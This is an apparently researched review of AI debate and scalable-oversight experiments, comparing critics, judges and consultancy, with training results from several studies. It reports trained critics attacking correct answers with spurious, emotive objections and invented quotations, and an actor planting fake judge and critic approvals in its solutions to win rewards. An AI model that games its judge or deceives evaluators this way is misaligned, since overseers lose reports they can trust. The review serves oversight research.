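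A judge's written check may also be less independent of the critic than it looks. The June update reports the judge's recall separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 in the first group to 0.466 in the second for Qwen3.5-35B, although this judge seemed to check nearly everything. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, which seldom checked. Some fall is expected because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, and the two judges aren't strictly comparable because a better critic fails only on harder questions. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

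That conclusion fits poorly with the claim that judges must check the objection. A judge that copied a better critic would show the same gains in macro-F1. Of the two conditions, the gap between critic and judge therefore has better support. The evidence that judges must check the objection is mostly a correlation across five pairs.

### Two transcripts

The paper's example of success is a programming problem about trees, in which one point is at the top and every other point hangs from a point above it. The program must build a tree of n points whose branch sizes add up to s, where a branch is a point and everything below it. With three points, the total is 5 if two points hang from the top one, and 6 if all three form a chain. If s is any other number, the program should print "No". The actor's program rejects totals that are too large, but it rejects small totals only if they are below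 n, so it accepts impossible totals such as 3 and 4.

When the judge saw only the answer, it worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program, which fails six of ten hidden tests. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

In the full transcript, the critic agrees with the wrong program throughout, although Elasky and colleagues credit it with the argument about the smallest possible total. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out that the smallest total is 2n − 1 and that the program would therefore fail. It then recalled that it was not allowed to change its position, and argued that the program was correct. The judge may have got the idea from this working, which appears in the transcript, but reached the right verdict by overruling both models. The same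 thing happened in the paper's successful grid puzzle, where the judge took up a doubt that the critic had raised and dismissed.

The example of failure comes from the gpt-oss pair. The problem is to find how many grid points one must block to seal off a disc of radius n. The actor's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. This gives the right answer for the three sample inputs but not for n = 4, where the program prints 16 and the correct answer is 20.

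The critic disagreed, at first without giving a reason. It then claimed that the program multiplies n itself by four and so prints 12 for n = 3, where the correct answer is 16. The actor pointed out that the program does print 16, but the critic repeated the claim and added that the program prints 0 for n = 0, when it actually prints the correct answer, 1.

The judge went through five inputs, found that the critic had misread the program, and accepted the wrong answer with 99% confidence. The critic's verdict was correct, but its counterexample was false and the judge was right to dismiss it, although the paper describes the judge as ignoring a correct counterexample. The judge's mistake was to use the actor's formula to fill in the expected outputs, so its test with n = 10 could not reveal that the formula was wrong.

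Elasky and colleagues chose three transcripts as illustrations, and none of them shows the judge confirming a sound objection from a critic that disagreed with the actor. Three transcripts can't overturn results from hundreds of debates.

### Rebuttals and a second consultant

Removing the two rounds of speeches made no measurable difference on the three successful pairs. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 99.2% of the Gemini answers, 96.3% of the Qwen3.5-122B answers and 94.1% of the Opus answers. With Qwen3-4B as judge on code, the speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the score did not improve. For the 120 puzzles with the Gemini pair, a critique without speeches cost about $15, compared with $59 for a full debate.

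This result may apply only to debaters that cannot change sides. In the tree problem, the most useful thing a later speech could have contained was the bug the critic had just found, but the rules kept the critic from reporting it. The experiment also does not show whether rebuttals help when models are trained on the judge's verdicts.

A debate gives the judge more text and uses more computation than a single consultant does, and either might explain the gain. As a control, Elasky and colleagues ran two consultants on the programming problems, each writing and defending its own program. The paper reports that the score with two consultants was 2.1 points higher than with one for the Qwen3.5-35B judge (p = 0.24) and 5.6 points lower for Qwen3-4B (p = 0.003). The main text gives these figures in a sentence about closing the gap to debate, so they are easy to misread as a comparison between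 debate and two consultants.

The other scores suggest how large the gap between debate and two consultants is. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, debate scored 0.833 and two consultants scored 0.717, a difference of about 12 points. The gap would probably be smaller with the simpler prompt, because these scores come from the original prompt, which lowered consultancy's scores. With Qwen3-4B, debate had no advantage over a single consultant.

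The control also doesn't test a more likely explanation, that the judge improves because it learns a better model's verdict. The second consultant defends a different program, so the judge never gets a second opinion on the first. A more informative control would show the judge whether the critic agrees but not why. If the judge did as well as it does with the full objection, the content of the objection would be unnecessary.

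### The mostly negative forerunner

Four months before the June update, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results. Their debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and their judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. The worst results came from coding debates in which two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own program and both programs were wrong. The judge was right 11% of the time after these debates and 62% after consultancy. The researchers thought a judge that sees two confident debaters answering each other assumes one of them must be right.

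In the later preprint, Elasky and colleagues blame faulty tests and unclear instructions instead. They reviewed the original coding benchmark and found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, but its test was written for a series one day shorter. Both debaters wrote reasonable programs and the judge accepted them, but these counted as false acceptances because the programs failed the test.

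On the grid puzzles, a GPT-5-nano judge was right 72.6% of the time after an actor-critic debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Bad tests can't explain this result. Debate did better than consultancy, by 80.1% to 75.0%, only when the debaters submitted the best of four drafts of each speech. The later experiments used stronger models and different problems and focused on debates about a single answer. Any of these changes could have produced the better results.

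### Auditing a critic before using it

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. They identified the two conditions after seeing which pairs succeeded. Three pairs met both conditions and two met neither, so nobody can tell from these data whether either condition alone would be enough. The critic and judge always came from the same company and usually the same model family, so they may share blind spots. The tasks also made checking easier, because a judge can test a claim about a program on a small input. In reading comprehension, a dispute may be about what a character meant, and the study doesn't show that the same conditions would predict success there.

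Anyone who wants to use a critic can still measure the conditions on their own questions. Elasky and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample of answers whose correctness is known, and using debate only if the critic classifies them better than the judge does alone. Their results suggest a somewhat fuller procedure:

1. Score the judge with the answer alone, and try more than one prompt. A simpler prompt raised Qwen3.5-35B from 0.661 to 0.746 on code without any critic.
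2. Score the critic's decisions to agree or disagree on the same answers. If it does no better than the judge, a critique is unlikely to help.
3. Score the judge with the critique, counting false acceptances and false rejections separately. If the judge only matches the critic, test whether the critic's bare verdict works equally well.
4. Score the judge again on just the answers that the critic got wrong. A judge that nearly always follows the critic here offers little protection if the critic becomes less reliable.

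The sample can't be very small. The margin of error on debate's gain was about two to four points with 976 problems and eight to ten with 120, so about 500 problems should give a margin of three to five. The last step needs more data than the others because a good critic is seldom wrong. The Gemini critic misjudged only about 11 of 120 answers. Contractors could add wrong answers by planting bugs, as McAleese and colleagues had them do, but planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own bugs. The audit also needs repeating when the actor improves, since false objections do more damage when most answers are right.

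## Critics made stronger by selection or preference training

A developer whose critic fails an audit could try to improve it by sampling many critiques and keeping the one that most persuades the judge, or by training the critic on the judge's preferences between pairs of arguments. Both methods reward the critic for winning, whether or not it is right. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does. A critic could win more debates without getting better at that. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether stronger debaters leave the judge better informed.

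### Debaters and a judge trained together

Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic ran the first of these tests, using two-option QuALITY questions and a judge that could not see the story. The debaters and the judge all started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In the company's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's.

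The debaters were trained with a short run of reinforcement learning. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the judge's score for the opposing answer. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the right answer from the arguments, using 1,586 questions with known answers. A "blind" judge was trained on the same questions without the arguments. The test used another 500 questions.

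| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The 4.6-point gain came from training the judge, since each row averages over the same range of weak and strong debaters and only the judge changes from row to row. Training and best-of-N selection both made the debaters more persuasive, and their effects were additive. However, the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend as evenly matched debaters improved. It depended heavily on the difference in strength between the two debaters, although less so for the fully trained judge. This suggests that strengthening a critic without strengthening the actor could lead a judge to reject right answers.

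Before Anthropic began training the judge alongside the debaters, the debater learned to defend wrong answers by conceding that the right answer looked correct at first glance, then claiming that a closer look favoured its own. The untrained judge tended to accept this argument. The problem went away once the judge was trained too, presumably because a judge trained on the right answers can learn that this pattern is a sign of a wrong one.

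### Preference training over two turns

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Each debate had two turns, with both sides writing at the same time.

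GPT-4-Turbo needed training before it could serve as the judge in the experiment. Untrained, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were defending the right answer, and it was badly overconfident. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,611 debates and consultancies that people had judged in earlier experiments. About a tenth of those human verdicts were wrong, but the training still made the judge more accurate and brought its stated probabilities closer to how often it was right.

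The debaters first learned to imitate earlier debates and then trained by a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO uses pairs of outputs with a label on the better one, and makes the model more likely to write the better output without letting it drift far from where it started. A label of this kind doesn't record how much better the output is. The variant uses the judge's confidence in the debater's side at the end of the debate. If two speeches for the same side lead to average confidences r₁ and r₂, training aims for a preference for the first speech of

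P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the confidences are 0.80 and 0.60, the target is about 80%. If they are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is about 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that is probably noise. Ordinary DPO would treat the first speech as the clear winner in both cases.

In a debate with several turns, the judge gives its verdict only at the end, so an opening speech has to be scored indirectly. The researchers had one debater write two versions of its opening, and then two versions of its second speech after each, which produced four complete debates. A second speech's score is the judge's confidence in the one debate that contains it, and an opening's score is the average over the two debates that follow from it. Each set of four debates gives three training pairs. With 1,252 questions and two sides per question, that made 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

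Over preference training, the debater's win rate against the other saved versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the final version beat the starting version 82.5% of the time. When each version debated a copy of itself on 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the first (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters never trained on the right answers. The judge's accuracy also improved on the harder third of the questions, where the starting model chose the wrong answer when asked to pick a side.

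Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted the starting model's answer 36% of the time and the final model's about half the time, but the judge's accuracy didn't change. The researchers had trained away much of this judge's tendency to agree, so this is a fairer test than those in which consultants win by flattering an agreeable judge.

### What the stronger debaters did differently

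Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy, which helps show where debate's advantage comes from. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One consultant | 68% | – |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately, scores averaged | 72% | The case for the other answer |
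| Two opposed consultants in one transcript | 75% | Direct comparison |
| Debate | 77% | Replies, and training against an opponent |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from a single consultant require no criticism. The other two may not come from criticism either. In a one-turn version, debaters and paired consultants write in the same format without seeing each other's speeches, and differ only in their training. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start and more accurate with the debaters in the second half of training, although the difference from the last consultant was not significant. Training against an opponent seems to have taught the debaters something useful even when they had nothing to reply to.

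The debaters probably learned to quote more, since the final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The final consultant's speeches contained 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained with. Their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates from the training judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, and they seem to have learned what appealed to one particular judge.

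This may explain why Anthropic found no clear benefit from stronger debaters, since the amount of quoted text there stayed roughly constant during training. The two projects differ in many other ways, but their results fit the evidence-delivery explanation because stronger debaters clearly helped the judge only where they also quoted more.

In an earlier report from the same project (July 2024), the NYU Alignment Research Group found that judges became more accurate as debaters improved, but found the same effect in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features. The debaters in that report differed in their underlying model as well as in training and selection, so some of the effect may have come from debaters reading better. The final paper compared versions of a single model.

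Reedi and colleagues later tested whether selecting debating instructions for wins is worse than selecting them for accuracy directly. They evolved one set by how often the instructions won and another by how often a pair of debaters led the judge to the right answer. The instructions selected for wins often did as well or better on new questions, and they emphasise that the drop in accuracy from training to test was smaller for these instructions, by up to 13.94 percentage points. That largest difference came from the smallest model with three training questions. With 100 questions, the advantage was 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but for the middle model, selecting for accuracy was better by 1.6 points. Using known answers to select instructions therefore added little in this experiment, but the evidence that selecting for persuasion generalises better is weak.

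### Selecting from a tree of solutions and critiques

In all these experiments, debaters defended answers they were assigned to questions about a text hidden from the judge. In a 2026 study by the research group Arcadia Alignment, the actor writes its own solution and the judge sees everything. The study replaces training with best-of-N selection, which takes less compute and can strengthen the actor and the critic separately. Khan and colleagues selected each argument against a dummy opponent, whereas in this study every critique attacks an actual solution.

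For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The critic had to argue that the solution was wrong and could not concede, while the actor had to defend the solution. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, then read each exchange and judged whether the solution was correct, answering "yes" or "no". The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500, so the main experiment had only 28 questions.

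There is no need to sample again to find out what best-of-n selection would do. Rank the N items in a pool from 1 (worst) to N (best). Best-of-n draws n items at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest-ranked. The item of rank r is the one kept if no draw ranks above r and at least one draw is r itself, which has probability

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, each item has a 2% chance of being selected at n = 1. At n = 10, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, for the best item, about 3% for the tenth-best, and about 0.03% for an item in the middle of the ranking. At n = 20, the best item's chance rises to 33%. The critic uses the same rule with the ranking reversed, because its objective is a low score from the judge.

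The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate:

1. For each critique, weight the rebuttals by the rule and average the judge's scores.
2. For each solution, weight the critiques by the reversed rule and average again.
3. Rank the solutions by these averages and weight them by the rule.
4. Add up the weights of the correct solutions, which gives the actor's accuracy.

An example with invented numbers shows why a stronger critic should help. The judge gives a wrong solution a score of 0.6 after most critiques, but 5 of the 50 critiques contain a counterexample that lowers the score to 0. With an ordinary critic, the average score is 0.54. A best-of-ten critic has a 65% chance of drawing at least one of the five, so the average falls to about 0.21. If a correct solution scores 0.5 whatever the critic writes, the wrong solution scores higher on average with the ordinary critic but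 lower with the best-of-ten critic.

Choosing the solution the judge scores highest can raise the actor's accuracy without making the judge more accurate. For example, a judge that gives every right solution 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3 might reject them all, but the highest-scored solution would still be right whenever the candidates include a right one.

### Results by task

The questions came from LiveCodeBench, which has programming-contest problems; ARC-AGI-1, an older set of coloured-grid puzzles; and miniF2F, which has mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, which left room for selection to improve accuracy.

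| Task | Select solutions with the judge alone | Add a critic | Strengthen the critic | Add a rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rises, accuracy falls | Accuracy rises | No measurable change | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises | No measurable change | Accuracy rises further |
| Lean proofs | The judge can be exploited | Accuracy rises | No measurable change | Accuracy falls, win rate rises |

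Without a critic, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench picked programs that looked more convincing to the judge but were correct less often, which is a clear case of judge hacking. An ordinary critic was enough to counter this, by lowering the scores of wrong programs that had looked good. Strengthening the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't explain why rebuttals hurt on Lean. A likely reason is that neither model could run the proof checker. If the critic correctly objects that a step fails, the actor still has to insist that it works. A weaker judge has no simple way to settle a dispute about how Lean behaves, whereas it can at least trace a program by hand on a small input.

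To control for the extra text in a debate, the researchers gave the actor a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate. This improved its solutions on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean, so it is the better way to use the computation when the goal is better Lean proofs.

The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and in a second sample of 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time. When the researchers also let the judge reason before answering on LiveCodeBench, the only notable change was that selection without a critic became more accurate.

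### Why a stronger critic made so little difference

The effect of strengthening the critic varied between questions, which the averages don't show. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because the selected critiques were more likely to contain a numerical counterexample. It did harm on another question, where none of the critiques had a working counterexample and selection could favour only the most persuasive of the failed attempts. The strongest critique there offered a "concrete failing case", but its own working showed that the program handles that case correctly.

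The study's example of success is less clear-cut than it looks. The program has to compute the expected number of steps for a random walk on a tree to visit every point. The actor had guessed a formula that fits the sample input. In a weak critique, the critic tried a tree with a centre and two leaves, calculated an average of 6 steps, and conceded that the formula also gives 6. The judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic tried the same tree, calculated 4 steps and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

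The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach a leaf, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other leaf. Both critics found a real counterexample but got the arithmetic wrong. The second critic's error happened to support its case, and selection rewarded that critic for the judge's reaction. The judge would have reacted the same way if the formula had been right and the critic's 4 had been the only mistake.

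The critics were also handicapped because the researchers had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money. The critic had to look for flaws while writing to the judge, and it often announced and withdrew several before finding a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to be suspicious. Private reasoning would let a critic discard its false starts, which should improve ordinary critiques but might leave selection with even less to add.

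None of this proves that strengthening the critic is useless, and Arcadia Alignment calls its results inconclusive. With little selection of solutions, even a perfect judge can't improve accuracy much. If 30% of solutions are right, the better of two is right at most 51% of the time. With strong selection of critiques, the result is noisy because it depends on only a handful of them. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly, but the effect was within the margin of error. The benefit might appear only on harder questions, or once the actor has learned to beat an ordinary critic. Best-of-N selection also treats every question separately, so unlike full training, it can't reinforce a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that with full training, critics with no word limit came to win almost every time by writing at length.

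### Criticism or averaging

A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's study offers another explanation. Extra critiques can help by making it more likely that one of them is devastating, or by having the judge evaluate the same solution more times, so that its random errors average out. The follow-up found that averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had almost none, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

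With the "ordinary" critic, the study averages each solution's score over all 50 critiques, but without a critic, the judge scores each solution only once. Some of the benefit of adding a critic could therefore come from averaging 50 verdicts instead of using one. A fairer comparison would average 50 verdicts on reworded versions of the same question, with no critiques.

A 2026 version of the image game from the original debate proposal includes a comparison of this kind. An image is divided into 36 cells, and the judge, a small image classifier, sees only four. In consultancy, the actor names a label and chooses all four cells. In debate, the critic chooses two of them and tries to lower the judge's score for the actor's label. The players are exhaustive searches rather than language models. The experimenters weaken them by quantilization, which makes a player pick at random from its best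 few or best few hundred moves instead of always making the best one.

At the weakest setting, every choice of cells is random. The actor names the label with the highest average score over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, which amounts to a vote among many copies of the judge. On six image sets, stronger consultants did worse than this vote, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points at full strength, because they found unusual sets of cells that fooled the judge. Debate at full strength scored between 4.0 points below the vote and 1.8 points above it. Even at the best setting, debate's lead was under one point on four of the six image sets and never more than 2.9 points.

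The critic therefore protected the judge from being exploited but added very little information. When the judge trained on the kind of evidence each game produces, it became harder to fool, and the critic's protection no longer helped. On handwritten digits, with a judge that could see the actor's label, the actor was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and between 88.3% and 94.1% in the various forms of debate.

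In the image game, which has no arguments, a few random cells often reveal what a picture shows. Random lines from a story seldom answer a question about it, so averaging would be a much weaker alternative in the hidden-text setting. Averaging is a stronger alternative for code and mathematics, where the judge already has the whole solution and can be asked about it as many times as the budget allows.

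## Actor and critic trained against each other by reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a critic that wins with a trick becomes more likely to use it again. Two experiments in 2026 trained an actor and a critic against each other on mathematics problems, one at Google DeepMind and one in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In both, the critic learned to attack correct answers. The DeepMind judge stayed fairly reliable anyway, but the MATS judge rejected more and more correct answers.

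### The training loop

Both experiments repeat the exchange of solution, critique and verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment at DeepMind, the actor's reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it writes high-reward solutions and critiques more often.

One model plays both actor and critic under different instructions, and it reasons privately before it writes. The judge is a separate, weaker model that stays fixed during training, so its weaknesses don't change.

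After training, the researchers discard the critic and use only the actor's first answer. In a post about the project, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the actor's answers become more correct. They therefore mainly measure the actor's accuracy on new problems. The judge's reliability matters because it determines what the actor learns.

This loop tests a critic much harder than a single debate does, because in a single debate neither model has practised on the judge. Over thousands of debates, both models learn what the judge rewards, including mistakes nobody knew it made. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at winning the judge's approval transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every problem, while the mathematics differs.

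The reward also gives the critic an incentive to mislead the judge. If 75% of the actor's answers are correct and the judge makes no mistakes, the critic's average reward is 0.25. With the same set of answers, the critic can raise that average only by getting the judge to reject correct ones.

Debate theory often leaves out how the debaters learn the way the judge rules. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), if both debaters already know this, the actor's best strategy is to give the true answer with arguments that nobody can refute. In training, the debaters can learn it only from the judge's past verdicts.

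### A critic that attacked everything

In the MATS experiment, the actor and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model. The researchers compared four kinds of training. In consultancy, the actor was rewarded for the judge's approval, and there was no critic. A short debate added a critique, and a longer one also added a rebuttal from the actor and a closing speech from the critic. In the fourth kind, the actor's reward depended on the true answer. A run of the longer debate took about 100 training steps of 512 debates each and cost around $250.

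The actor's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate methods led to higher final accuracy than consultancy and lower than training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, all four methods gave similar results because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

The judge's own accuracy was much worse. In the longer debate with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct answers. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

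The transcripts show that the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not anything was wrong. These objections, which the researchers call spurious critiques, included calling a solution incomplete or short of the standard of a proof. In the longer debate, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the closing speech, when the actor could no longer reply.

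The researchers blame two features of the game: the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the answer, with no separate reason to be honest, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the actor can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

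The actor was able to keep improving while its judge got worse because training, like best-of-N selection, needs only a judge that scores right solutions higher than wrong ones. For each problem, the researchers ran eight debates and subtracted their average reward from each debate's reward, so only the differences between solutions counted. The table compares two hypothetical judges when 75% of answers are right.

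| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC | Actor's gain from being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 74% | 0.09 | 5 points |
| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 46% | 0.25 | 25 points |

The harsh judge is wrong more than half the time, but it gives the actor a much stronger training signal for correctness. If six of eight solutions are right, the average reward from this judge is about 0.24. A right solution receives 0.06 more than that and a wrong one 0.19 less. The benefit lasts only while the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 5% of both, the actor can no longer learn from the rewards.

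These results come from one random seed. The researchers say they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they did not test a critic that stays fixed while the actor trains. The gain over consultancy is therefore much less certain than the critic's tactics, which anyone can read in the transcripts.

### A critic that kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They measured accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

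| Source of the actor's reward | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on true answers serves as an approximate upper limit, so the critic's contribution is

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap. This percentage is less exact than it looks because both differences are small. At 73.69%, the lower end of the paper's 95% interval for debate, the critic would have closed only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident, since the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent.

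Without a critic, the actor's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient declined steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the actor's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not collapse. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers cannot see the peak and stop training there on tasks without known answers.

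Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on its own verdicts, without reference answers, fails for structural reasons because those verdicts don't reliably track correctness. The DeepMind runs without a critic used a separate judge and failed in a similar way. The actor learned to insert remarks into its solutions as if they came from the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

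One of these solutions answers a problem in which a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, in order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The actor reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of letters 1 to 7 remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding up the cases gives 704 orders. The solution also included invented comments in which a critic found no flaws and a judge called the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the solution.

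The actor trained with a critic did not develop this habit, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Slower training may explain part of debate's stability. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the actor's solutions. An actor that trains more slowly takes longer to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The three baseline runs varied the random seed, not the training speed, so they don't show what slower training would do without a critic. However, the actor in the debates seems to have stopped improving by the 40% point and then held its level, whereas a slower baseline would presumably still peak near 72.6% and then begin to decline.

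### What the trained critics wrote

The good results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The actor's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and all three prevented this. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the actor's accuracy held. They now think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless something restrains them.

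The 100-word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. It applies only to the text that the judge sees, so the critic can still reason privately at any length.

Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. With one prompt, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer. With another, it was instructed never to suggest that the solution was correct. Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was correct. By the end it rarely did with either prompt, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

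Most of the trained critics' objections were about either steps that the actor had skipped or left unjustified, or ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The judge often found the first kind convincing. Complaints about wording occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority. In their post, Kenton and colleagues also describe critics that insisted, in critiques full of bold type and capital letters, that the solution contained a catastrophic error.

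One of the paper's transcripts shows a critic helping the judge as intended. The actor had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity, assumed that the quantity could reach that bound, and arrived at about 15.86. The critic objected that at the bound, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge checked this objection at length, confirmed it and rejected the answer. The correct minimum is about 15.97, so the actor's answer was close enough to look plausible.

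In another transcript, the actor correctly found two values that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic claimed the actor had contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through that case, found no contradiction and accepted the answer. In both transcripts, the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them, but the researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

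### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

Letting the actor reply to the critique brought no advantage with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself would depend more on the debate. To test this, they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words.

Over the course of training, this judge was most reliable when it saw the solution, critique and rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The actor's accuracy followed the same order. When the weakened judge saw a rebuttal, the actor it trained was almost as accurate as an actor trained by the standard judge without a rebuttal. The two judges' coefficients also fell at similar rates, although the weakened judge's started lower. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter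 more than how good it is at the start.

Training speed also complicates this result. In a three-turn debate, only a third of each batch trains the actor's first answer, compared with half in a two-turn debate and all of it without a critic. The actor's solutions therefore received the least training in the three-turn debate, which was the most reliable condition.

The critic behaved worst with the weakened judge. It routinely made up quotations from the actor's solution or falsely claimed that the actor had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed when the actor could not reply. With a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the actor also started using capital letters and making accusations.

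In one of these exchanges, the actor correctly solved a pair of equations, x^y = y^x and y = ¾x. The critic identified no error and only asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative and at what the actor had concluded from it. The actor replied that the derivative was standard and restated what it showed, and the judge accepted the answer. Even a short reply like this is useful, because a critic can give a vague warning without finding an error, and the warning could make a judge that can't do the calculation doubt the answer.

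Kenton and colleagues also gave the weakened judge a critic instructed to mislead it. This critic kept inventing errors despite training, and the judge performed worse. But the actor's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. As in the MATS experiment, the actor learned useful mathematics from an unreliable judge.

### Critics rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could do better by fixing the actor and training the critic with the true answers in two ways.

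In one version, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying the actor's answers as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. The critic made slow progress in this second version. It could learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble learning to make the judge recognise them. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic needs to be better than the judge at classifying answers, but this result suggests that may not be enough.

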